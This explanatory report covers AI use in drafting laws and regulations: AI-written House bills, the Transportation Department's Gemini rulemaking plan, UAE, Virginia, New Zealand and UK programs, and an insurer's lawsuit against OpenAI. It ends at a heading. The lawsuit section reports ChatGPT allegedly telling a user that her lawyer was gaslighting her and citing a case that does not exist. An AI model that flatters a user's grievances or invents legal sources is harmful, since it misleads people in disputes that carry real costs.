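Identity checks don't reduce the volume of honest comments. An Irish appeals body, the Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information, took a simpler step in April 2026 and stopped accepting appeals by email, after receiving long AI-written submissions with errors and irrelevant material. People must now appeal by post or through a web form with a word limit. In internal messages obtained for TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026), one official doubted that the form would help, since people could paste AI text into it, and another worried about access for people who struggle with technology. A colleague replied that the form would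 at least make it quicker to find the point of an appeal. Some appeals had become so long that staff risked missing it.

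## AI-drafted bills in the US House of Representatives

In August 2026, Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, and that the lawyers who check bills for the House of Representatives could not keep up. Several of its interviewees were anonymous. Figures from the lawyers' office do show a heavy workload, but most of the long-term growth in House bills came before ChatGPT was released.

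### What the House's drafters do

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel employs the nonpartisan lawyers who turn members' ideas into bill text. Its mission is to help the House achieve "clear, faithful, and coherent expressions of legislative policies", according to its head in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025). Members have rarely decided every detail when they come to the office. If a member wants to help waiters with child care costs, for example, the drafter has to ask who counts as a waiter, whether the money should come through the tax system, and what happens when a worker changes jobs.

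A mistake in a definition, a cross-reference or the placement of a clause can change who benefits from a law, even if the new provision itself is worded correctly. For example, the tips deduction in section 224 of the tax code also had to be added to a list in section 63. The list contains the deductions people can take on top of the standard deduction, a fixed amount that most taxpayers subtract from their income. A single waiter who earns $40,000 in 2025, including $15,000 in tips, and takes the standard deduction of $15,750 pays tax on $9,250 and owes $925. If the drafter had left the tips deduction off the list, the waiter could not combine the two deductions, so he would pay tax on $24,250 and owe about $2,670.

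TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) quotes Wade Ballou, who headed the office from 2016 to 2024, telling Politico that AI would miss the difference between a "tax credit, tax deduction, tax exclusion or a grant". For someone who pays tax at 12%, a $1,000 deduction saves $120, while a $1,000 credit can save the full $1,000. A grant can also reach people who owe no tax. An exclusion keeps the money out of income, which may reduce credits that depend on earnings. The Tax Free Tips Act would have reduced the credits of the waitress in Texas in this way.

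### Politico's account and the office's figures

*AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026) reports that Politico's Owen Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with that office. Four congressional staffers involved in drafting said AI use was becoming routine in the House, and one called this "absolutely terrifying". According to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, errors in the drafts included incorrect citations of existing statutes and definitions of "State" that covered only the 50 states, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from a federal program.

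The claim that got the most attention was that the lawyers spend longer repairing an AI-written bill than they would writing one from scratch. Stan attributes it to one anonymous person who has advised the office on technology. Engadget attributes it to Politico's sources in general, which makes the evidence sound broader than it is. Nobody has published a count of AI-written drafts or a record of the hours they take.

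The claim is still plausible. A drafter who starts from an idea can ask the member's staff what they want before writing anything. A drafter who starts from a finished text has to find out which of its dozens of choices the member made and which the model filled in. But lawyers are more likely to notice and remember the bad drafts. If a knowledgeable staffer corrects a chatbot's draft before sending it, the lawyers may never learn that AI was involved.

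Stan reports that Burke, testifying to Congress for the office in March 2026, said it had prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024, while members introduced 10,564. The office also prepared 21,484 amendments. That is roughly seven bills or amendments a week for each of the 68 lawyers it had in 2024.

The office has grown from 47 lawyers in 2018 to 78 now. The share with less than ten years' service rose from 40% to 58%, mostly because of hiring. The number with ten years or more also rose, from about 28 to about 33, but these senior lawyers have more work and more juniors to train.

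AI cannot explain most of the growth in bills. By Burke's figures, members introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–16 Congress and 9,709 in the 2021–22 Congress, which ended five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Almost four-fifths of the increase up to 2024 had happened by then. BPC Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the think tank Bipartisan Policy Center, gives another reason why Congress needs more drafting help. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended the practice of courts deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes, so Congress has to state more explicitly what it wants.

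In the first 60 days of the current Congress, in early 2025, the office received 5,623 requests, 72% more than in the same period two years before. Gizmodo's article on AI, *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’*, presented this as the increase for 2025, but Stan reports that over 13 months the increase was only 5.7%. Much of the early increase probably came from staff submitting requests at the start of a Congress in which one party controlled both chambers and the presidency. If chatbots were causing many more requests, the gap should have widened as more staff adopted them. Politico's sources could still be right about the time each draft takes, which a count of requests does not measure.

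### Chatbots in members' offices

There is better evidence that congressional offices use chatbots widely. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers and internal House and Senate policies. Lawmakers and staffers use AI to write speeches, sort mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. One Republican aide said he used Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills.

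The most public case came in the summer of 2026, when Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed an amendment to the annual defense bill. Its summary included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded", which a staffer had copied along with the chatbot's answer. Luna said that most staff use AI and that using it for a summary was not illegal. According to Gizmodo, an earlier post of hers seemed to confirm that Claude had at least edited the bill, but she deleted it and posted instead that the chatbot had only summarized it. The public still can't be sure whether Claude did more than write the summary.

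The House banned staff from using Microsoft Copilot in 2024 but allowed it a year later, as Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported. The House bought 6,000 licenses. Records of the House Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation show that 150 members' offices received them first and that every House office became eligible in January 2026. About half of the licenses are in use. Senate offices may use chatbots but not the most advanced AI tools, according to McDaniel's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026).

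House guidance forbids staff to put constituents' information into a chatbot or to let AI finalize legislation. So a staffer may ask a model to write a bill as long as a person makes the last changes, and the rule doesn't seem to require that person to understand the text. Most of the staffers who spoke to The Washington Post said they did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had disciplined anyone for breaking them.

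Some legislators are more cautious about using AI for analysis than for facts. Senator Angus King used Claude during a hearing in April 2026 to get figures on wind and solar capacity before questioning the energy secretary. He said in *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (Larreal, 2026) that it was very useful for data but that "you have to be careful with it" on analysis. Drafting a bill requires both facts and analysis, since the model must find the right section of existing law and work out what changing it would do.

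A few legislators have volunteered that they used AI to draft bills. NPR mentions Clyde Vanel, a New York assemblymember who used it in 2023 for a bill on tenants' access to rental agreements, and Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona representative who used ChatGPT for part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes. In 2023, legislators in a Brazilian municipality passed a law without knowing it had been written with ChatGPT. Stan reports no known case of Congress voting on a bill written entirely by AI.

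Amber Hulse, a South Dakota state senator with no full-time staff, told The Washington Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including writing legislation. Without a chatbot, a legislator in her position may rely on a lobbyist to draft bills.

### Losing the skill of drafting

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that lawmakers who depend on AI may never learn to write laws. Engadget summarizes Politico's sources as saying that congressional staff who let AI draft a proposal no longer have to "learn the issue as deeply".

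Congress was losing its skill at drafting laws long before AI could write bills. TaxProf Blog describes how the House wrote tax laws in the decades after the Second World War, when Ward Hussey was its main tax drafter. Members and specialist staff first agreed on the policy in a "conceptual markup", a committee session without any bill text. Hussey then questioned the staff about their choices and the alternatives before he and a colleague wrote the statute. In the mid-1990s the tax committee began to require bill text before its sessions. More outside groups supplied proposals, and more people helped write the wording.

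Under the old method, someone had to answer Hussey's questions before a bill existed, but a chatbot will produce one even if nobody has considered them. This matters more than a staffer's ability to write in the style of a statute, because a lawyer can fix the style later.

According to Burke, the office also teaches congressional staff, mainly through sessions in which lawyers and staff draft a bill together, but too much work leaves less time for these. Staff who arrive with finished text may miss this teaching. They can also skip the legal review, since the office recently created a "formatting only" track for clients who already have their own wording. The track is sensible when time is short because it frees lawyers to help members who want their advice, but it also means a chatbot's mistakes can reach the House floor if nobody else catches them.

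TaxProf Blog presents a different use of AI as more promising. A model could ask a staffer Hussey's questions, set out alternatives and write text only after the staffer and a human expert had settled the policy. Congress might then recover some of the expertise it has lost. It would be hard to persuade busy offices to work this way, because the same software will give them a complete bill in a minute.

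### The office's own use of AI

Stan reports that the drafting lawyers have also been testing an AI tool, Copilot. They use the Comparative Print Suite too, software that shows how a bill would change existing law. Ballou (2024), in *Statement of E. Wade Ballou, Jr., Legislative Counsel*, says that their office maintains the suite with the Clerk of the House and that the House released it to all staff in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared. The suite therefore predates the office's response to AI-written bills, although Engadget describes it as part of that response.

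The suite's great advantage over a chatbot is that it gives an error message when it can't find where a change belongs. If a bill would replace a phrase in a subsection that does not exist, the software stops, whereas a chatbot might invent a plausible result. These error messages should catch many of the wrong citations that Politico's sources complained about. They would not catch the missing entry in section 63, because a comparison shows only the changes a bill makes, not ones its drafter forgot.

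### Whether AI will make laws more complex

Sanders and Schneier expect AI to change what laws contain as well as who writes them. They argue that legislators who distrust the president want detailed statutes that leave agencies little discretion. Writing such statutes takes more labor and expertise than most legislators have, but AI can supply both cheaply. Sanders and Schneier therefore predict that laws will become more complex and that power will move from agencies to legislatures.

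Detailed drafting is expensive. Ballou describes a two-year apprenticeship for new drafters, each typically trained by two senior lawyers. But much of the expense comes from gathering facts and reaching agreement. Congress could have put the list of tipped occupations in the 2025 statute itself, and a language model could have typed it in seconds, but someone would still have had to check the tax records, hear from people who thought their occupation belonged on the list, and settle those disputes.

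The evidence that distrust leads to detail comes from a study of federal laws enacted between 1993 and 2014. Significant laws passed under divided government, when the president's party did not control all of Congress, were 65% more complex than similar laws passed under unified government. Complexity was measured by how precisely each law specified which agencies and officials would share power in carrying it out. The result is good evidence that legislators constrain a president they oppose, but weaker evidence that they want more detail on other matters.

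Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that Congress also has strong reasons to stay vague and leave the hard decisions to others. A member who votes for "clean water" pleases more people than one who votes to limit a particular chemical at a particular factory. Easier drafting does not remove this temptation, though *Loper Bright* makes vagueness riskier because a court may no longer accept the agency's attempt to fill the gap.

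It is unclear whether AI reduces the work of drafting bills. If Politico's sources are right, chatbots have made a draft easier to produce for the person who requests it but created more work for the lawyer who finishes it. Specialized tools may do better. In January 2026, a group of conservative House members used one to help prepare a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that the group built the tool to write provisions that comply with the Byrd Rule, which requires everything in certain budget bills to affect the budget. This task suits a model better than an open request for a bill because it is narrow and has published rules.

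AI could also make laws clearer without making them longer, by catching drafting errors like the one in Estonia's gambling tax law. Sanders and Schneier point to the Affordable Care Act, which limited certain tax credits to people who bought insurance through an exchange "established by the State". Many states had left the federal government to run their exchanges, and people there kept the credits only because the Supreme Court read the phrase broadly in 2015. A good AI checker might have flagged the phrase before the vote.

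More detailed bills would not necessarily give legislators more power. Legislators control agencies through a statute only to the extent that they chose its contents. If they pass provisions they haven't read, the choice was made by whoever supplied the text, who may be a lobbyist with a hidden client. They would also need people to check that the detail made sense, and Noveck (2025) notes in written testimony to a House committee that committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980. Agencies can also use AI to write rules on whatever a statute leaves open.

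Courts may gain more than either. *Ambiguity and Judicial Power on the Roberts Court* (Krishnakumar, 2026) reviews an article in which the law professor Abbe Gluck argues that power is shifting from Congress to the federal courts. When a statute was ambiguous, judges traditionally consulted committee reports and other evidence of what Congress meant. Gluck thinks the Supreme Court is abandoning ambiguity as the test for consulting that evidence. If judges rely more on their own reading of the words, a longer statute gives them more to interpret. Congress might write a hundred pages to restrain an agency, only for a court to interpret one of them differently than Congress intended.

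### A proposed amendment in California

NPR reports that Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce an amendment to the state constitution on December 7, 2026 that would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. The amendment would need approval from two-thirds of each house (54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators) and then from the state's voters. Krell chose an amendment over an ordinary bill because she wanted voters to decide the question.

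Legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarize laws, and Krell says she does not want to completely ban its use in drafting. But a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decision-making in its creation.

Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, sees reasons for and against relying on AI. Legislators who lean on it too much might stop thinking problems through and "start to abdicate to AI tools". In October 2026, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung cited Google's Gemini in support of his view on who could attend cabinet meetings, and critics objected that they had elected a president and not an algorithm. Coglianese expects Americans to react the same way. But he thinks AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking, since human legislators have biases and limitations too. He suspects that some of the opposition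 is an "ick factor" about laws that come from something non-human.

Violations of a law with Krell's aim would be hard to prove. Calo warns that any such law needs precision about "what it is that can't be used by whom", and Krell did not explain how anyone would determine that AI had replaced a human decision. Suppose a chatbot drafts the same tax bill, with a $25,000 cap, for two legislators. One thinks about the figure for five minutes and keeps it, while the other never notices it. The bills would be identical, and a majority of legislators would have voted for each. To determine which legislator had decided on the cap, a court would need chat logs, staff emails or testimony about what each was thinking.

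A company facing a large fine would have a strong reason to demand that evidence, even if no AI was used to write the law behind the fine. People who had relied on the law for years could lose its protection because of how one office wrote it. The amendment would not affect a lobbyist's draft that legislators passed without reading, as long as a person had written it.

Rules about how offices work would be easier to enforce. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan lets her staff use AI to speed up their work but not to generate final products such as floor speeches. Staff must complete training, and her office holds unannounced spot checks, according to The Washington Post. A legislature could adopt similar rules for bills and require a named person to explain each provision before a vote. If someone broke these rules, the legislature could discipline that person and leave the law in force.

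## Governments that draft rules and laws with AI

Unlike a bill, a regulation written by a US agency can become binding without a vote in Congress, so the main checks on a badly drafted one are public comments beforehand and the courts afterwards. Several governments now want language models to do part of the drafting of rules and laws, or to revise laws already in force. The US Department of Transportation's plan would leave the most choices to a model, followed roughly by the United Arab Emirates' program for updating its laws and Virginia's search for regulations to cut. New Zealand and Britain have given models narrower jobs, such as explaining a finished bill.

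### Gemini at the Department of Transportation

The Department of Transportation regulates the safety of aircraft, trains, pipelines and road vehicles. In January 2026, the nonprofit news organization ProPublica revealed the department's plan to draft regulations with AI, drawing on department records and interviews with six staffers. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration of the department's version of Google's Gemini in December 2025. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations.

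The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords, and got back something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency sets out a rule it wants to make. One staffer remembered that the text of the regulation itself, the only part anyone would have to obey, seemed to be missing. The rest, called the preamble, explains why the agency wants the rule. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad".

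A model that drafts a rule from a few keywords has to make nearly every choice itself. For a rule on brake inspections for freight trucks, it would have to decide which trucks the rule covers, how often they need an inspection, what counts as a failure and whether small firms get longer to comply. An employee who proofreads the draft might see a sensible-looking interval of 90 days and never consider 60 or 120.

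The plan's supporters mainly want speed. According to notes of a January 2026 meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. "We're flooding the zone," he said. He said that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule, and that the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one, just one that was "good enough."

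Complex rules can take months or years to write, so a faster draft is useful, but White House review, public comments and the final rule all come after the 30 days. For tax-free tips, the Treasury published its proposal 80 days after the statute passed, then took over six months to issue the final rule. If a model had written the proposal on the first day, the final rule would have come at most 80 days sooner, and officials would have had to skip the check of tax records they used to identify which occupations received tips.

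An adequate safety rule issued this year may prevent more accidents than an excellent one issued in three years, but only if its flaws are minor or easy to fix. To fix a flaw by amending the rule, an agency usually has to go through notice and comment again.

Staff told ProPublica that mistakes in the department's rules could lead to lawsuits, injuries and deaths, and one called the approach "wildly irresponsible". Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer of the department who left before the plan existed, compared it to having a high school intern write the rules. The department also has fewer people to catch mistakes. Since President Trump returned to office, it has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys.

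According to a staffer briefed on the matter, the U.S. Department of Transportation had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished in January 2026. It is not publicly known whether that rule has since been published, or whether any published rule began as a Gemini draft. The department's *AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, part of its AI strategy for 2026 and 2027, lists "AI-assisted rulemaking" among the ways to bring automated vehicles and other new technologies to market sooner.

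An AI policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), dated August 26, requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used in a final document. This would forbid the department to publish an AI draft that nobody had read. The policy doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, and its effective date is still a placeholder.

### What a court would look for

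The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires federal agencies to announce a proposed regulation, accept public comments, and justify the final rule in detail. People affected by the rule can then sue, and a court must set it aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". As the lawyer Jordan Ascher explains in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026), a rule fails this test if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

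The test comes from a 1983 case about the Department of Transportation itself. Its road safety agency had dropped a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seat belts, because it expected people to detach the belts. The Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. A model's draft could easily fail in the same way if it contained good arguments against the belts but left out the airbag-only option, and a proofreader would not notice the omission.

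The evidence an agency cites also has to exist. In August 2026, Christopher Cooper, a federal judge in Washington, temporarily blocked conditions that the Department of Health and Human Services had put on grants for preventing teen pregnancy. The conditions required every program to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the plaintiffs looked up the seven articles cited to support this requirement and found that two did not exist. Three citations named real authors but the wrong journals, and the similar articles those authors had written did not support the department's claims. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but the department had cited it on adolescents' decisions.

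Cooper in effect called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated" text, but the opinion did not need to settle who or what had written them, since a made-up source is no better if an employee invented it. The policy might not have survived even with accurate footnotes, because Congress had reserved 75% of the money for programs already proven effective, and the department had conceded in its own notice a "near absence" of body literacy standards nationwide.

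Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) granted only part of what the plaintiffs wanted, and the case is not over. The order concerns funding notices rather than a regulation, but the ban on arbitrary action applies to both. The department had cut tens of millions of dollars in grants before the plaintiffs sued (HealthDay, 2026), so a court may correct an error only after the error has done some damage.

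Agencies must also respond to significant comments, and a model could write convincing replies without any official considering whether the commenters were right. When commenters warned the Treasury that employers might disguise wages as tips, officials changed the rule. A model told to answer the comments might instead have written a polite, well-organized defense of the original wording.

Sorting comments carries less risk. At a July 2026 panel covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Cary Coglianese recalled that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. Software now does this quickly. Another panelist, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, warned that officials could as easily tell software to ignore every comment that mentioned race or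 gender. Ignoring those comments would be a human decision, and unlawful if it left significant comments unanswered, but software would make it much less work.

When an agency uses a computer model, for example to predict pollution, courts have long expected it to explain the model's assumptions and methods. Lauren McFerran, who heads the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, told the panel that a court may struggle to review a decision from a "black box". The difficulty depends on what the language model did. If officials chose the 90-day inspection interval from crash data and had Gemini write up their reasons, a judge could check those reasons against the data without knowing anything about Gemini. If Gemini chose the interval and then supplied the reasons, nobody at the agency could honestly explain why the interval was 90 days rather than 60.

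Ascher goes further and argues that an agency may not approve a model's output without review or merely proofread it, even if the text contains no errors. Officials would have to confirm for themselves that the reasoning is sound, which might take as much human judgment as writing an ordinary rule. Ascher acknowledges that no court has ruled on this argument. An agency could answer that junior staff and contractors have always written drafts, and that officials adopt the reasons as their own when they sign the rule.

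Ascher also reads ProPublica's reporting as evidence that models are "set to do the deciding", which is a stretch. One of the phrases Ascher relies on, about humans monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions", came from a panel on the department's general use of AI, where a cybersecurity official was predicting the eventual effects of adopting it. The demonstration is better evidence, since the presenter gave the model only a topic.

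Some people who don't oppose deregulation also worry about court defeats. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, told Stokel-Walker that governments can use AI but not as an excuse to cut corners, because a judge can strike down a rule if the agency skipped a required step. A rule that loses in court may take longer overall than one that officials wrote slowly.

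Careful checking could also use up the time that the model saved. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, Skerry argues that people would have to verify every item a model relied on and look for what it had left out, which would probably take longer than having experts assemble the evidence themselves. Public Citizen opposes agencies' use of AI at every stage of rulemaking, and the memo offers no measurements, but Skerry's argument resembles the complaint about chatbot-written bills in Congress. A trial in which two teams of rule writers did the same job, one with Gemini and one without, would cost little compared with a bad safety rule.

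### Finding out which rules AI wrote

A challenger can't argue that an agency rubber-stamped a model's draft without knowing that the draft existed. The law professor Bridget Dooling points out that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rules, and that readers may not be able to tell. Courts also apply a "presumption of regularity": they assume that officials did their jobs properly unless someone shows otherwise. The public has usually not known which employees or outside interests wrote a rule, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Dooling thinks this may have been acceptable while people could reasonably assume that the agency controlled the writing.

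One remedy is to ask the agency about its use of AI in a public comment. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, argues that agencies already have to disclose the important facts and methods behind a proposal. Even if this duty doesn't cover every use of AI, an agency probably has to give a reasoned reply to a comment that argues for disclosure. Ascher's organization, Governing for Impact, submitted such a comment on a proposed rule about the federal workforce. It asked whether the agency had used AI and, if so, what prompts staff had entered, what the AI had produced and how staff had checked it.

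The Department of Transportation might be unable to answer, because under its AI policy the system automatically deletes prompts and outputs after seven days. If the department published a Gemini draft and, like the Treasury with its rule on tips, took comments for a month, the prompts could be gone before most people had commented. Employees must move anything that counts as an official record into proper storage before it is deleted. The important exchanges might therefore survive, but only if a busy employee recognizes within a week that a prompt shaped the rule.

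The department could solve most of the problem by keeping the prompts for each rule with the rule's other supporting documents. It could then explain what the model had done in a short note in the preamble. The policy directs officials to enforce AI labeling rules "to the greatest extent practicable", but it doesn't specify whether a published regulation needs a label.

### The United Arab Emirates' plan for faster laws

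On April 14, 2025, the ruler of Dubai, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that the United Arab Emirates would use AI to help write its laws. According to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, a new Regulatory Intelligence Office would use AI to produce a plan covering federal and local law. The system would connect to government departments, the courts and policy trends abroad, and "regularly suggest updates".

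If courts kept hearing disputes over when landlords must return deposits, the system could detect the pattern, compare other countries' rules and propose a deadline. In one respect this would give a model more influence than the American plan would, because the model would help choose which laws need changing. But it would make suggestions to rulers, who could take as long as they liked to consider them.

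Sheikh Mohammed said that AI would speed up the issuance of laws by up to 70%. It is unclear what this figure is based on or what it means. If a law now takes ten months, cutting the time by 70% would leave three months, while working 70% faster would leave nearly six. If drafting took three of the ten months, a model that drafted instantly would still leave seven, so reaching either target would require speeding up other stages too.

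Schneier on Security argues that drafting rarely holds up a law. Most of the time is spent amending the text, bargaining and reaching agreement, even when the negotiators are a small group of monarchs. Although AI can't make them agree, it might shorten some of that process by answering their questions sooner.

The government has promised to spend more than $3 billion on becoming "AI-native" by 2027. As of late 2026, there seem to be no public figures on how many laws the system has helped to write or how long they took, so the 70% is still a target.

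The stronger objection is that the plan could concentrate power. The UAE is a federation of monarchies that doesn't directly elect its legislators, and AI would give its hereditary rulers another tool for enacting and enforcing what they want. If AI also makes laws more detailed, as Sanders and Schneier predict, officials and judges will have less room to soften a harsh rule. The rulers already face few formal checks, so it is hard to say how much would change in practice.

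The plan also promises "interactive platforms" where the public can give input on legislation. Schneier on Security calls this the plan's most interesting possibility and cites experiments from Kentucky to Taiwan in which civic groups use AI to help governments hear from residents. A migrant worker who speaks little Arabic might be able to explain a problem with a labor law in Hindi or Tagalog. But this input gives people power only if somebody has to respond to it. An American agency that ignores a significant comment risks losing in court, and the announced plan does not appear to put Emirati rulers under similar pressure.

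### Virginia's target of one-third less regulation

Virginia's program starts from existing rules, so the model has less to write from scratch. In July 2025, then-governor Glenn Youngkin ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a startup founded that year. The aim was to reduce regulation by one-third. According to McQue, the software scans regulations and guidance documents for ways to streamline them. Vulcan says its platform combines federal, state and local laws with court decisions, and can propose new wording with supporting citations.

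Finding something to cut means comparing a regulation with the statute behind it. A statute might require restaurants to keep meat below a certain temperature. If a regulation repeats this, deleting the repetition changes nothing. But if the regulation adds a requirement, not in the statute, that staff check the temperature every four hours, deleting it may change what happens in the kitchen. Software can find both passages, but whether the four-hour check is worth the trouble is a policy choice. An official who has to meet a target of cutting one-third has a reason to accept whatever the software suggests.

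McQue gives the target but no measured result. There is a reported result from Ohio, which began using AI to revise its administrative code in 2020. Jon Husted, the state's lieutenant governor at the time, says the project removed 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation. He is now a US senator and wants the federal government to do the same, so he has an interest in calling the project a success. It is also impossible to tell from a word count whether businesses saved any money or whether anyone lost a useful protection.

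A better test would be to give a sample of Virginia's regulations to experienced lawyers and to the software, and compare the cuts they recommended. Coglianese suggested to McQue a similar test for draft laws, in which trained people and models would look for errors in the same text. Virginia could then follow up on the cuts it had made to learn what reading the regulations can't show, such as whether inspectors found more spoiled meat after the state dropped the four-hour check.

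McQue also named the US Department of Education and a South Carolina group that campaigns against regulation as users of Vulcan's software. In a comment under the article, Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, denied working with either but did not mention Virginia.

ProPublica cites a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office then associated with Elon Musk, that proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. The software would draft the documents and attorneys would edit them. Agencies generally have to follow the same procedure and give the same quality of explanation when they remove a regulation as when they make one. The airbag case of 1983, for example, was about a rule that the Department of Transportation had dropped.

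### Explaining bills in New Zealand and searching the law in Britain

In 2025, New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tried AI on a much smaller task. According to Stokel-Walker, a model wrote first drafts of explanatory notes, which accompany a bill and explain it clause by clause. By that stage, people have already chosen the policy and written the bill. A misleading note can still do harm, because a busy member of parliament may read it instead of the clause. The office worried about relying too much on AI and losing control of its data.

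The notes could also help catch mistakes. If a model's explanation of a clause differs from what the drafter intended, the model may have misread the clause, or the clause may be badly worded. In Estonia, a clause accidentally left online casinos untaxed. A plain explanation might have made clear that it covered only games of skill.

Humphrey is the British government's set of AI tools for civil servants. One of them, Consult, sorts responses to public consultations into themes. The government said that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses about reform of the water industry in around two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. It estimated that such tools could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year.

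Twenty-two hours is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. They may have checked the themes and a sample of responses, which would show what most people said but could miss a flaw that only one engineer had noticed. Consult influences which arguments reach the people who choose the policy. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, told Stokel-Walker that people still need to check the themes, and that the government should be open about when it uses AI.

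Two other Humphrey tools, Lex and Parlex, leave even less of the work to the model, since neither has to determine what a new law should contain. Lex helps officials find and summarize the laws relevant to a question. Parlex does the same with past debates in Parliament, so officials can anticipate how members might react to a proposal.

They can still mislead by omission, as the search program in the 2023 tax experiment often did. An official who asks Lex about water pollution and gets three relevant statutes may not suspect a fourth. But a lawyer who knows the field can spot a missing statute fairly quickly, while someone reviewing a Gemini draft would have to reconstruct choices that nobody at the agency had made.

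## The lawsuit over ChatGPT and the unauthorized practice of law

In March 2026 an insurance company sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had practiced law without a license by helping a woman challenge a settlement she had signed. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ described the suit as among the first to accuse a major AI platform of the unauthorized practice of law (UPL). The woman is not a party to the suit, so the public account of what ChatGPT told her comes mainly from the insurer, which she had sued twice.

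### The insurer's allegations

According to the complaint (Nippon Life, 2026), Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer with Nippon Life, the American subsidiary of a Japanese insurer. She began receiving benefits in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. The insurer stopped paying in November 2021 after deciding that she was no longer disabled, and she sued. In January 2024 she accepted a payment and gave up all claims related to the policy. The court dismissed her case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

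A year later, she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement was based on errors and omissions. He disagreed and reminded her that the case was closed for good. Nippon Life alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was, because his letter dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility. She then fired her lawyers, told ChatGPT about the settlement and asked how to undo it.

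ChatGPT allegedly drafted a motion under Rule 60(b), which lets a federal court reopen a finished case for a few reasons, such as new evidence or fraud. In the motion, she argued that her former lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and that she had learned some of the terms only later. A lawyer would probably have seen a problem with the first argument, since the rule's fraud provision covers misconduct by the opposing party, not by a litigant's own lawyer. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

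By then Dela Torre had started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to it. The insurer lists 30 further filings in the first case and 58 in the second, though it seems to have counted one twice. It says ChatGPT wrote or helped write them. One filing demanded proof of injury from a Nippon Life lawyer who had asked for more time after an accident, and others accused him of forgery. The same lawyer's name is on the complaint against OpenAI, which is a reason to be cautious about its description of her filings as a campaign of revenge.

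The evidence that ChatGPT wrote the filings is mostly stylistic. Nippon Life points to their phrasing and layout, and to a scales-of-justice icon that also appears in ChatGPT's answers. A false citation is more persuasive. Dela Torre cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina about an arbitration clause, but no such decision exists at that citation. When someone acting for Nippon Life asked ChatGPT about the case, it gave the same citation and year. The Illinois Supreme Court did decide an arbitration case called *Carr v. Gateway* in 2011, so the model may have attached false details to a real name. The chat logs would be better evidence than either the style of the filings or the false citation.

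Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants the court to bar OpenAI from helping Dela Torre with legal matters or practicing law in Illinois.

### How states came to restrict legal practice

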